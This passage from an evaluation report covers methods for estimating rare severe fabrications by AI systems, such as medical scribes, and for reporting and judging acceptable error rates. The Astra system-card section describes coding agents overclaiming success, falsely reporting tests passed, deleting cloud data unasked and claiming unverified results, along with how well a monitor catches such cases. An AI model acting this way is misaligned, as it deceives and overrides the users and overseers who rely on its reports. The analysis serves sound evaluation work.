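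Angell and colleagues also estimated hallucination rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so their study is the closest of these to this report's subject. But hallucination rates include trivial fabrications as well as severe ones. To estimate the rate of severe fabrications, an evaluator would have to alter the model to produce more of them, and then grade them. The evaluator would also need a separate estimate for each transcript and couldn't assume that similar transcripts have similar rates, because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

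Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, varied the input instead of the model. They studied a much simpler event, in which the model's first choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token. They used models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by commercial standards, and gave them random strings of eight kinds, including hexadecimal characters and English words. The target tokens came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. The researchers measured these rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs for each kind of string, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

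Two of the four methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely and then reweight them. The other two work even if the event never occurs in the sample. They record the activations just before the model outputs a token and extrapolate from them. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent. Searching for inputs worked best overall, followed by the decomposition, while the simplest method did barely better than guessing the same value for every token.

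Wu and Hilton recognise that a single token is very different from a dangerous claim, and that a developer worried about one particular token could simply filter it out. They suggest defining broader events by asking a second model a yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether a piece of code contains bugs. The question could also be whether a note contains a fabrication that meets the definition of the top severity level. They did not test this approach, and their methods rely on random strings in which every token is independent, unlike the tokens in a consultation transcript.

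### Approaching the event in steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one tiny probability with several larger ones. The evaluator chooses a series of levels that lead to the rare event and estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one before. If there are five steps and each has a probability of 0.1, then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/100,000

She might start with 1,000 samples and keep the 100 that come closest to the event. She copies these until she has 1,000 again, changes the copies slightly at random, and rejects any change that leaves a copy farther from the event than the farthest of the 100. Then she repeats the process. In the ideal case, 1,000 samples at each of the five steps give an estimate with a standard error of about 21 percent. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million samples for the same precision, though splitting needs extra computation to change the copies.

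Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the same tiny models and single-token events as Wu and Hilton. Splitting relies on very small changes, which can't be made to a sentence, so they change the model's activations instead. They rate each set of activations by the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. The event occurs when the gap reaches zero.

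Whether splitting beat the older decomposition depended on how the researchers penalised mistakes. Splitting was more accurate on average, whereas the decomposition tended to estimate too high. When an estimate that was ten times too low cost the same as one that was ten times too high, splitting won on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. The decomposition won when low estimates cost more. Under one such penalty, which Wu and Hilton had also used, the cost of an estimate *q* when the truth is *p* is

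p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, nearly five times the 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high. An estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty, which is a problem because some methods often return zero. Parulekar and Liu designed a family of penalties that stay finite at zero and let the evaluator set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates.

When fabrications can be fatal, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. Even so, it seems better to use the more accurate method and add an explicit safety margin than to rely on a method that happens to overestimate, because nobody knows how large that method's error will be on a new model.

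Splitting needs a score that rises gradually as an output gets closer to the event. A severity scale can't supply one, because a less severe error isn't a step toward a more severe one. Slight changes to a note with the wrong clinic name, for example, won't lead to a false allergy line. A further problem with changing activations, which Parulekar and Liu acknowledge, is that some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any text a person could type.

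In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, produces whole stories that are very hard to read or extremely improbable. Their program repeatedly cuts a story off, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours unusual stories. They then reweight the stories to recover the original probabilities. The same method could in principle work on consultation notes, but it has to score the text after every change, and no formula can score danger to a patient the way one can instantly score readability.

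### Extrapolating from commoner failures

The method of Reichherzer and colleagues, called ALE, starts from the two versions of the model described earlier, before and after training on secure code. Call these M and N. The training made insecure code less likely, so exaggerating the opposite change should make it more likely. For each possible next token *u*, they set

log p(u) = log p_M(u) + α × [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z

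where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the original, and positive values give models that fail more and more often.

They then choose a value of α where failures are common but not yet close to certain. To find it, they scan across values of α and measure how far each altered model has moved from the original, which requires no grading. In the example with secret tokens, they chose 4.5 and generated 1,024 answers, 124 of which were insecure. They used the token probabilities of those 124 answers to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate was changing with α, then extrapolated in a straight line back to the trained model at α = −1.

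The straight line is the weak point. With an illustrative slope of 1.7, the failure rate at −1 would be

(124/1,024) × e^(−5.5 × 1.7) ≈ 1 in 100,000

If the true slope were 10 percent steeper, the rate would be about 2.5 times lower. Even so, when Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000.

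They also reweighted the same answers by importance sampling as a check. This worked well when failures took only one form, but it could fail badly on longer code when the altered model's failures differed from the real model's. In one such case, the reweighted estimate was about 1 percent of the direct count, while ALE's was about 30 percent too high. The same could easily happen with medical notes. If the altered scribe invents doses while the real one wrongly records that patients have no allergies, reweighting the invented doses won't show how often the real scribe makes the allergy error.

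ALE needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model and a round of training that changed how often the failure occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code, and used a program to decide whether the code was insecure. If someone had two suitable versions of a scribe, doctors, rather than a program, could grade its notes, because reading 1,024 notes would cost only about £5,000 per reader.

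Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over the number of prompts. Some prompts are far more likely than others to draw out a bad answer, and the more prompts people send, the worse the worst one will be. The researchers estimated this probability for each prompt in a small set, took the ten highest values and fitted a line to predict the worst prompt in a larger set. In their formula, the negative logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example:

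| Prompts | Probability of a bad answer to the worst one | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 0.2% | 6.1 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1.7% | 4.1 |

A test with 1,000 prompts would probably find no failures, but among 100,000 users, someone might send a prompt that fails one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all long superseded. They usually forecast the probability that a model would write one specific sentence with instructions for making a dangerous chemical or biological substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000 prompts, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the settings they tried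 for this task. Their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a hospital. The forecasts also depend on only ten prompts, so a different test set can change them noticeably. Jones and colleagues assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts. That assumption would fail for a scribe tested in general practice and then used in an intensive care unit, because the new consultations would involve more drugs and more chances to invent a dose.

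### From a rare output to a graded fabrication

Each of these methods estimates how often outputs receive a particular label, so labelling errors distort the estimate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless notes, the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high, even if the method measures the label's frequency perfectly. Most of these researchers avoided the problem by choosing events that a program can recognise, such as one token or an insecure comparison, but anyone who uses a model judge to study severe fabrications will face it.

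The most practical way around this is probably to start with fabrications that are short and predictable. Many notes have a field for allergies, and a false denial takes only a few forms, such as "no known drug allergies" or "NKDA". An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities could take transcripts in which the patient reports a serious allergy and calculate the probability that the model fills the field with each phrase. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of their specific sentences in much the same way. The evaluator needs no judge, because every phrase is false for these transcripts and doctors can grade each allergy once in advance.

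If the probability is 1 percent for one transcript in 1,000 and almost zero for the others, the average is 1 in 100,000, and she has measured it without waiting for the error to occur. She could then fit Jones and colleagues' line to the ten worst transcripts to forecast what might happen at a larger clinic. To get a rate for all notes, she would multiply the average by the share of real consultations in which a patient reports a serious allergy. That rate covers only the fabrications she thought of in advance, so doctors would still need to read a random sample of notes to look for others.

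## Reporting severity results and deciding what is acceptable

Suppose an evaluator tells a hospital that 0.1 percent of an AI scribe's output contains severe fabrications. The hospital can't tell whether she means one claim in 1,000 or one note in 1,000, whether "severe" includes errors that waste an appointment or only those that cause a death, or whether she tested ordinary consultations or ones designed to provoke errors. Even with those answers, someone still has to decide whether 0.1 percent is low enough.

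### What a report should contain

A usable report gives the number of errors at each severity level, the number of outputs graded, the unit of grading, and an uncertainty interval for every rate. It includes the definitions of the levels and their anchor examples. If people graded the outputs, the report describes their expertise and how well they agreed with one another. If a language model graded them, the report includes the model's exact version, the full prompt, and the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate at the highest severity level. The report also describes how the evaluator chose the outputs, including any search for rare cases and the correction for it.

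The central result can still be short:

"Two doctors graded 10,000 notes drawn at random from May's consultations. Four notes contained a claim that could kill a patient if a doctor relied on it (0.04 percent, 95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.10 percent)."

With only four severe notes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two and a half times the reported rate.

### Major errors in ChatGPT's answers

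AI developers usually publish a system card, which describes their tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) separates major factual errors from minor ones. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web, and had a language model with web access look for errors in the answers. The models are now old, but the chart of the results is a good test of the list above.

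| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Major errors seem to have fallen more than errors in general. If the first column pools the claims from all responses, incorrect claims per response fell by 70 percent, from about 1.12 for o3 to about 0.34 for gpt-5-thinking. The share of responses with a major error fell by 78 percent. Either a smaller proportion of gpt-5-thinking's errors were major, or its major errors were concentrated in fewer responses. Determining which would require a count of major errors, which the chart doesn't include.

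The severity of these errors is also unclear, because OpenAI doesn't define "major" where it reports the results. A fatal dose and the wrong winner of an election might both count as major, so readers can't use the 4.8 percent figure to estimate harm.

OpenAI reports the results without a sample size or confidence intervals. If it graded 500 responses per model, the 95 percent interval around gpt-5-thinking's 4.8 percent would run from about 3.2 to 7.0 percent. With 5,000 responses, it would run from 4.2 to 5.4 percent. The difference between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is too large to be explained by chance at either sample size. But the difference between o3's 22.0 percent and GPT-4o's 20.6 percent could be due to chance even with 5,000 separate responses from each model.

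OpenAI checked its grader by having people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75 percent of the claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did. This is some reason to trust the grader on whether a claim is true, but it provides no evidence on whether the grader can tell a major error from a minor one, or how many false claims it never extracted.

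The 75 percent agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the checked claims the grader and the people marked as incorrect. If each marked half, kappa would be 0.50, but if each marked a fifth, it would be only 0.22. The checked claims probably weren't a random sample either. The grader marked at most 12.9 percent of any model's claims as incorrect. If people marked no more than that, the two could disagree about 25 percent of a random sample only if they almost never marked the same claims as incorrect.

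### How the measure changed

OpenAI used the measure again in its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, and described GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. According to the news site Aigazine, the new chart gave GPT-5 Thinking a major-error rate of 7.3 percent, up from 4.8 percent in GPT-5's original system card, but put its incorrect claims at about 1.1 percent, down from 4.5 percent. If Aigazine read the chart correctly, the most likely reason the two rates moved in opposite directions for nominally the same model is a change in the prompts, the grader or the model's settings, so the two sets of figures can't safely be combined into one trend.

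The following spring, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) instead counted errors of any severity, testing models on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. It reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

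Suppose a model makes 10 claims per response, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. Then 65 percent of its responses contain an error. If a new version cuts the chance to 7.7 percent but makes 12 claims per response, 62 percent of its responses contain an error. The error rate per claim has fallen by 23 percent, but the share of responses with an error has fallen by only 5 percent. A developer could honestly publish either figure, so a report needs both.

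OpenAI's wording is also ambiguous. If the newer model's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct, at most 81 percent of the older model's claims were right, since no claim can be more than 100 percent likely to be correct. That could be true of such difficult conversations, or OpenAI may have meant that 23 percent fewer claims were wrong. Reporting the underlying rates would have made this clear.

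OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring severity, because one of its three prompt sets contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. But it too counts any factual error, so a response that answers a question about chemotherapy correctly but gets a hospital's founding year wrong counts as a failure on a high-stakes prompt. Sorting by topic has the same weakness as sorting prescription errors by field. OpenAI warns that the values don't reflect how common errors are in ordinary use.

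OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users flagged an error to measure whether a model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures for the company's current flagship. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. Testing for repeated errors is useful because users noticed those errors and objected to them. But an error that a user notices may be less dangerous than one she misses, and neither measure shows how many of Astra's errors are major. These later cards therefore don't update the 4.8 percent figure from 2025.

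### The severity levels in the Astra card

OpenAI does grade severity elsewhere in the Astra card, for misaligned behaviour, which roughly means a model acting against what its user would want. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn with simulated tools. It then used a language-model monitor to grade the result from 0 to 4.

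| Level | Meaning or example | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Low-severity behaviour, such as overstating confidence or overclaiming success | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 | Behaviour a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 4 | Behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan | 0 | 0 |

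The scale covers some fabrications but doesn't grade factual accuracy in general. If a coding agent reports that its tests passed when it never ran them, the monitor can flag the report as deceptive. In an internal research draft described in the GPT-5.6 card, the model wrote that an equation had been computed and verified although it knew this was false. But a model that gives the wrong dose of a drug by mistake hasn't misbehaved by this scale. Level 4 depends on the model's plan rather than the damage, so a mistake without a plan couldn't reach it, even if it killed many people.

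The simulation is reported much better than the factuality results. Because OpenAI gives the counts, anyone can calculate that Astra's 53 percent reduction in level 3 flags has a 95 percent interval of roughly 30 to 69 percent, if the flags are treated as independent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter announcement, gives only "roughly half as many flags", which is not enough to calculate an interval.

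| Item | GPT-5 factuality | Astra simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Counts at each level | Shares only, with major and minor claims pooled | Counts for levels 3 and 4, a pooled share for 1 and 2 |
| Unit and denominator | Claims and responses, number not given | 54,218 tasks |
| Intervals | None | None, but readers can calculate them |
| Definitions and examples | "Major" not defined | Levels 3 and 4 defined, with examples of level 3 |
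| Judge | Unnamed model with web access | Unnamed monitor |
| Choice of outputs | Prompts representative of ChatGPT use | Past internal coding tasks that OpenAI could reconstruct |

The main uncertainty in the simulation is the monitor's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless task in 2,000, it would produce 27 false flags, most of Astra's total. The GPT-5.5 card reports OpenAI's measurements of how often an earlier monitor caught real cases. That monitor was run ten times on each of 21 transcripts that people had labelled level 3 and caught them 97.6 percent of the time, but it caught only 69 percent on 63 borderline transcripts. When the researchers removed a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it still rated 95 percent of level 3 cases at least level 2, but rated fewer than half of them level 3. The monitor could therefore rate a new kind of severe failure as mild,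 leaving it among thousands of other mild flags.

Comparisons between cards are also risky. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that its levels are "not directly comparable" to earlier ones, and by the time of Astra it was tracking 11 categories, up from 6. Running the models being compared on the same tasks with the same monitor avoids this problem, and evaluators should do it whenever they change a scale.

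### Combining severity with likelihood

Even with a good report, a hospital still has to decide which errors it can accept. In English clinical safety practice, staff rate each hazard for severity and likelihood, then use a table called a risk matrix to find the overall risk rating. That rating determines whether they can accept the hazard or must reduce it first. The harm table that Asgari and colleagues used provides the severity scale for such a matrix.

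In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that a risk matrix puts very different risks in the same cell, can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and depends on subjective inputs that two users may interpret differently. He also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when more severe hazards are less likely. Fabrications tend to follow that pattern, with many trivial errors and few fatal ones.

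A matrix with four cells is enough to show the problem. Suppose a hospital measures severity in extra days a patient spends in hospital, and likelihood as the chance that a fault harms someone this year:

| | Chance under 50% | Chance of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days or more | Medium | High |
| Under 50 days | Low | Medium |

It then rates three faults in its scribe:

| Fault | Chance | Days | Expected days (chance × days) | Rating |
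|---|---|---|---|---|
| False allergy line | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Wrong dose | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| Invented test result | 65% | 10 | 6.5 | Medium |

The hospital would fix the wrong doses last, although they do more than twice as much expected harm as either of the other faults. Dividing a hazard into several entries can also lower its rating in the matrix. If the log lists a fault separately for six drugs, a 60 percent chance of harming someone becomes six chances of roughly 14 percent each. Each entry would count as unlikely, though the patients face the same danger.

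Defenders of matrices reply that Cox's comparison is unfair because people usually turn to a matrix when they have no reliable numbers to multiply. Without one, staff would realistically settle the question by arguing in a meeting, and a matrix at least makes them write down their assumptions. Matrices also work better with more levels, set in tenfold steps, which keep mild and severe hazards further apart. Cox himself proposed design rules, such as never placing a top-rated cell beside a bottom-rated one. Some defenders add that expected harm isn't the only thing that matters. A hospital may reasonably worry more about one disaster than about many small injuries that add up to the same harm, and it can build that preference into the ratings.

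These replies justify using a matrix to sort a long hazard log before anyone has measured much, but not after an evaluation has produced rates. Even with tenfold steps between levels, a matrix can rank a more harmful fault below a less harmful one. A fault that causes 9 days of harm 9 times a year causes 81 days in total, but it falls in a lower severity level than one that causes 10 days of harm once a year. An evaluator who knows that one scribe makes 4 potentially fatal errors in 10,000 notes and another makes 9 would discard most of what she measured by reporting both as "low likelihood".

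### The effect of volume

Likelihood also depends on how much people use the system. A potentially fatal fabrication in one answer per million sounds negligible. A general practice that writes 20,000 notes a year would expect one such error every 50 years. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would produce

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 a day

The practice and the chatbot's developer could rate the same test result at opposite ends of the likelihood scale, and both would be right. Likelihood in a matrix should therefore mean the chance of harm over a stated period and deployment, not the chance per output.

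Developers often cite only the rate when arguing that fabrications are acceptable. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast changes in several kinds of misbehaviour by having the new model answer past ChatGPT conversations. It didn't consider the increases especially risky, because the overall rate of fabricated facts was very low and its judge for that category was known to be imprecise. The judge's imprecision is a good reason to doubt that fabrications increased. But a low rate is reassuring only if the volume is small or the fabrications are mild, and OpenAI didn't grade their severity in the forecast.

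The rate is arguably worth considering too, because a patient whose doctor uses the scribe faces the same danger whether it writes notes for 20,000 or 50 million other people. A limit based only on total harm would let a small company sell a far more dangerous product than a large one could. The rate describes the risk to each person, and the total shows how much harm the developer could prevent by fixing the fault.

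### Choosing a limit

An absolute limit is the simplest rule. For example, a hospital might accept no more than one potentially fatal claim per 10,000 notes. Every supplier knows the target in advance, and nobody can excuse a dangerous product by pointing to a worse one. The exact number is hard to defend, however, because one in 9,000 isn't much worse than one in 10,000. A limit of zero avoids that problem, but no finite test can show that a system meets it.

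The hospital should compare the permitted rate with the top of the interval, not with the observed rate. One severe note in 20,000 is half the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, but the 95 percent upper limit is about 1 in 4,200, so the scribe hasn't passed. If there were ten severe notes in 200,000, the observed rate would be the same, but the scribe would pass because the upper limit would be about 1 in 11,800.

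The second rule compares the system with people who do the same job. If doctors make dangerous errors more often than the scribe does, rejecting the scribe will hurt patients, even if the scribe fails an absolute limit. This argument is strong where a human alternative exists, but the comparison is hard to make. The same graders have to apply the same scale to both sets of notes without knowing who wrote them. They would need about 235,000 notes from each side to have the usual 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000. At £5 a note, that would cost about £1.2 million per side.

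Doctors and AI scribes may also make different kinds of mistakes. If doctors invent more but omit less, as in the clinical-note study, which of them does better depends on how someone weighs inventions against omissions. Doctors' mistakes are also fairly independent of each other, whereas a fault in one scribe can recur in every hospital that uses it. The right comparison is usually between a doctor working alone and a doctor checking the scribe's draft, who may catch its mistakes or may stop reading carefully.

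Developers mostly compare a model with its predecessor, which is easier than setting a rule for what is acceptable but doesn't replace one. gpt-5-thinking had 78 percent fewer responses with major errors than o3, but the remaining errors could still be unacceptable.

The third rule limits expected harm. For false allergy lines, an evaluator would repeat the earlier calculation of how many patients receive the wrong drug, but for a whole year's notes. This accounts for volume and the doctors' checks, and it is closest to what a health service cares about, but it depends on the least certain numbers. If the estimates of the chance that nobody corrects an error and the chance that someone acts on it could each be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of nine. A supplier could also meet the limit by assuming that doctors will catch nearly everything, which moves the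 responsibility onto them without making the scribe any safer.

The rules can lead to different decisions even when every number is known. Suppose a scribe writes a dangerous false allergy line in 1 of 20,000 notes, and doctors working without the scribe write one in 1 of 12,000. On the earlier figures, 2 percent of these lines lead to a patient receiving the wrong drug.

| Rule | Practice with 20,000 notes a year | Health service with 50 million notes a year |
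|---|---|---|
| At most 1 error in 10,000 notes | Passes | Passes |
| No worse than doctors | Passes | Passes |
| At most 1 patient harmed a year | Passes (0.02) | Fails (50) |

Rejecting the scribe across the health service would be a mistake. If the same 2 percent applied to the doctors' own errors, their notes would harm about 83 patients a year, so a rule meant to reduce harm would lead to 33 more injuries. Expected harm is therefore a poor test of whether to use a system unless it is compared with the harm from the alternative. It is more useful for deciding how much effort to put into safeguards once the system is in use. Fifty injuries a year would easily justify having a pharmacist check every allergy field, while one every 50 years might not.

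A hospital should probably decide whether to adopt an AI scribe by comparing its error rate with that of the doctors, and also set an absolute limit in case the doctors' rate is high. Where no person did the job before, as with a chatbot that answers medical questions late at night, the alternative might be a web search or no advice at all. Few evaluators have measured either, so the decision has to rely more on an absolute limit. Whichever rule the hospital picks, it should write down the threshold for adoption before it sees the results, along with the error rate at which it would switch the scribe off.
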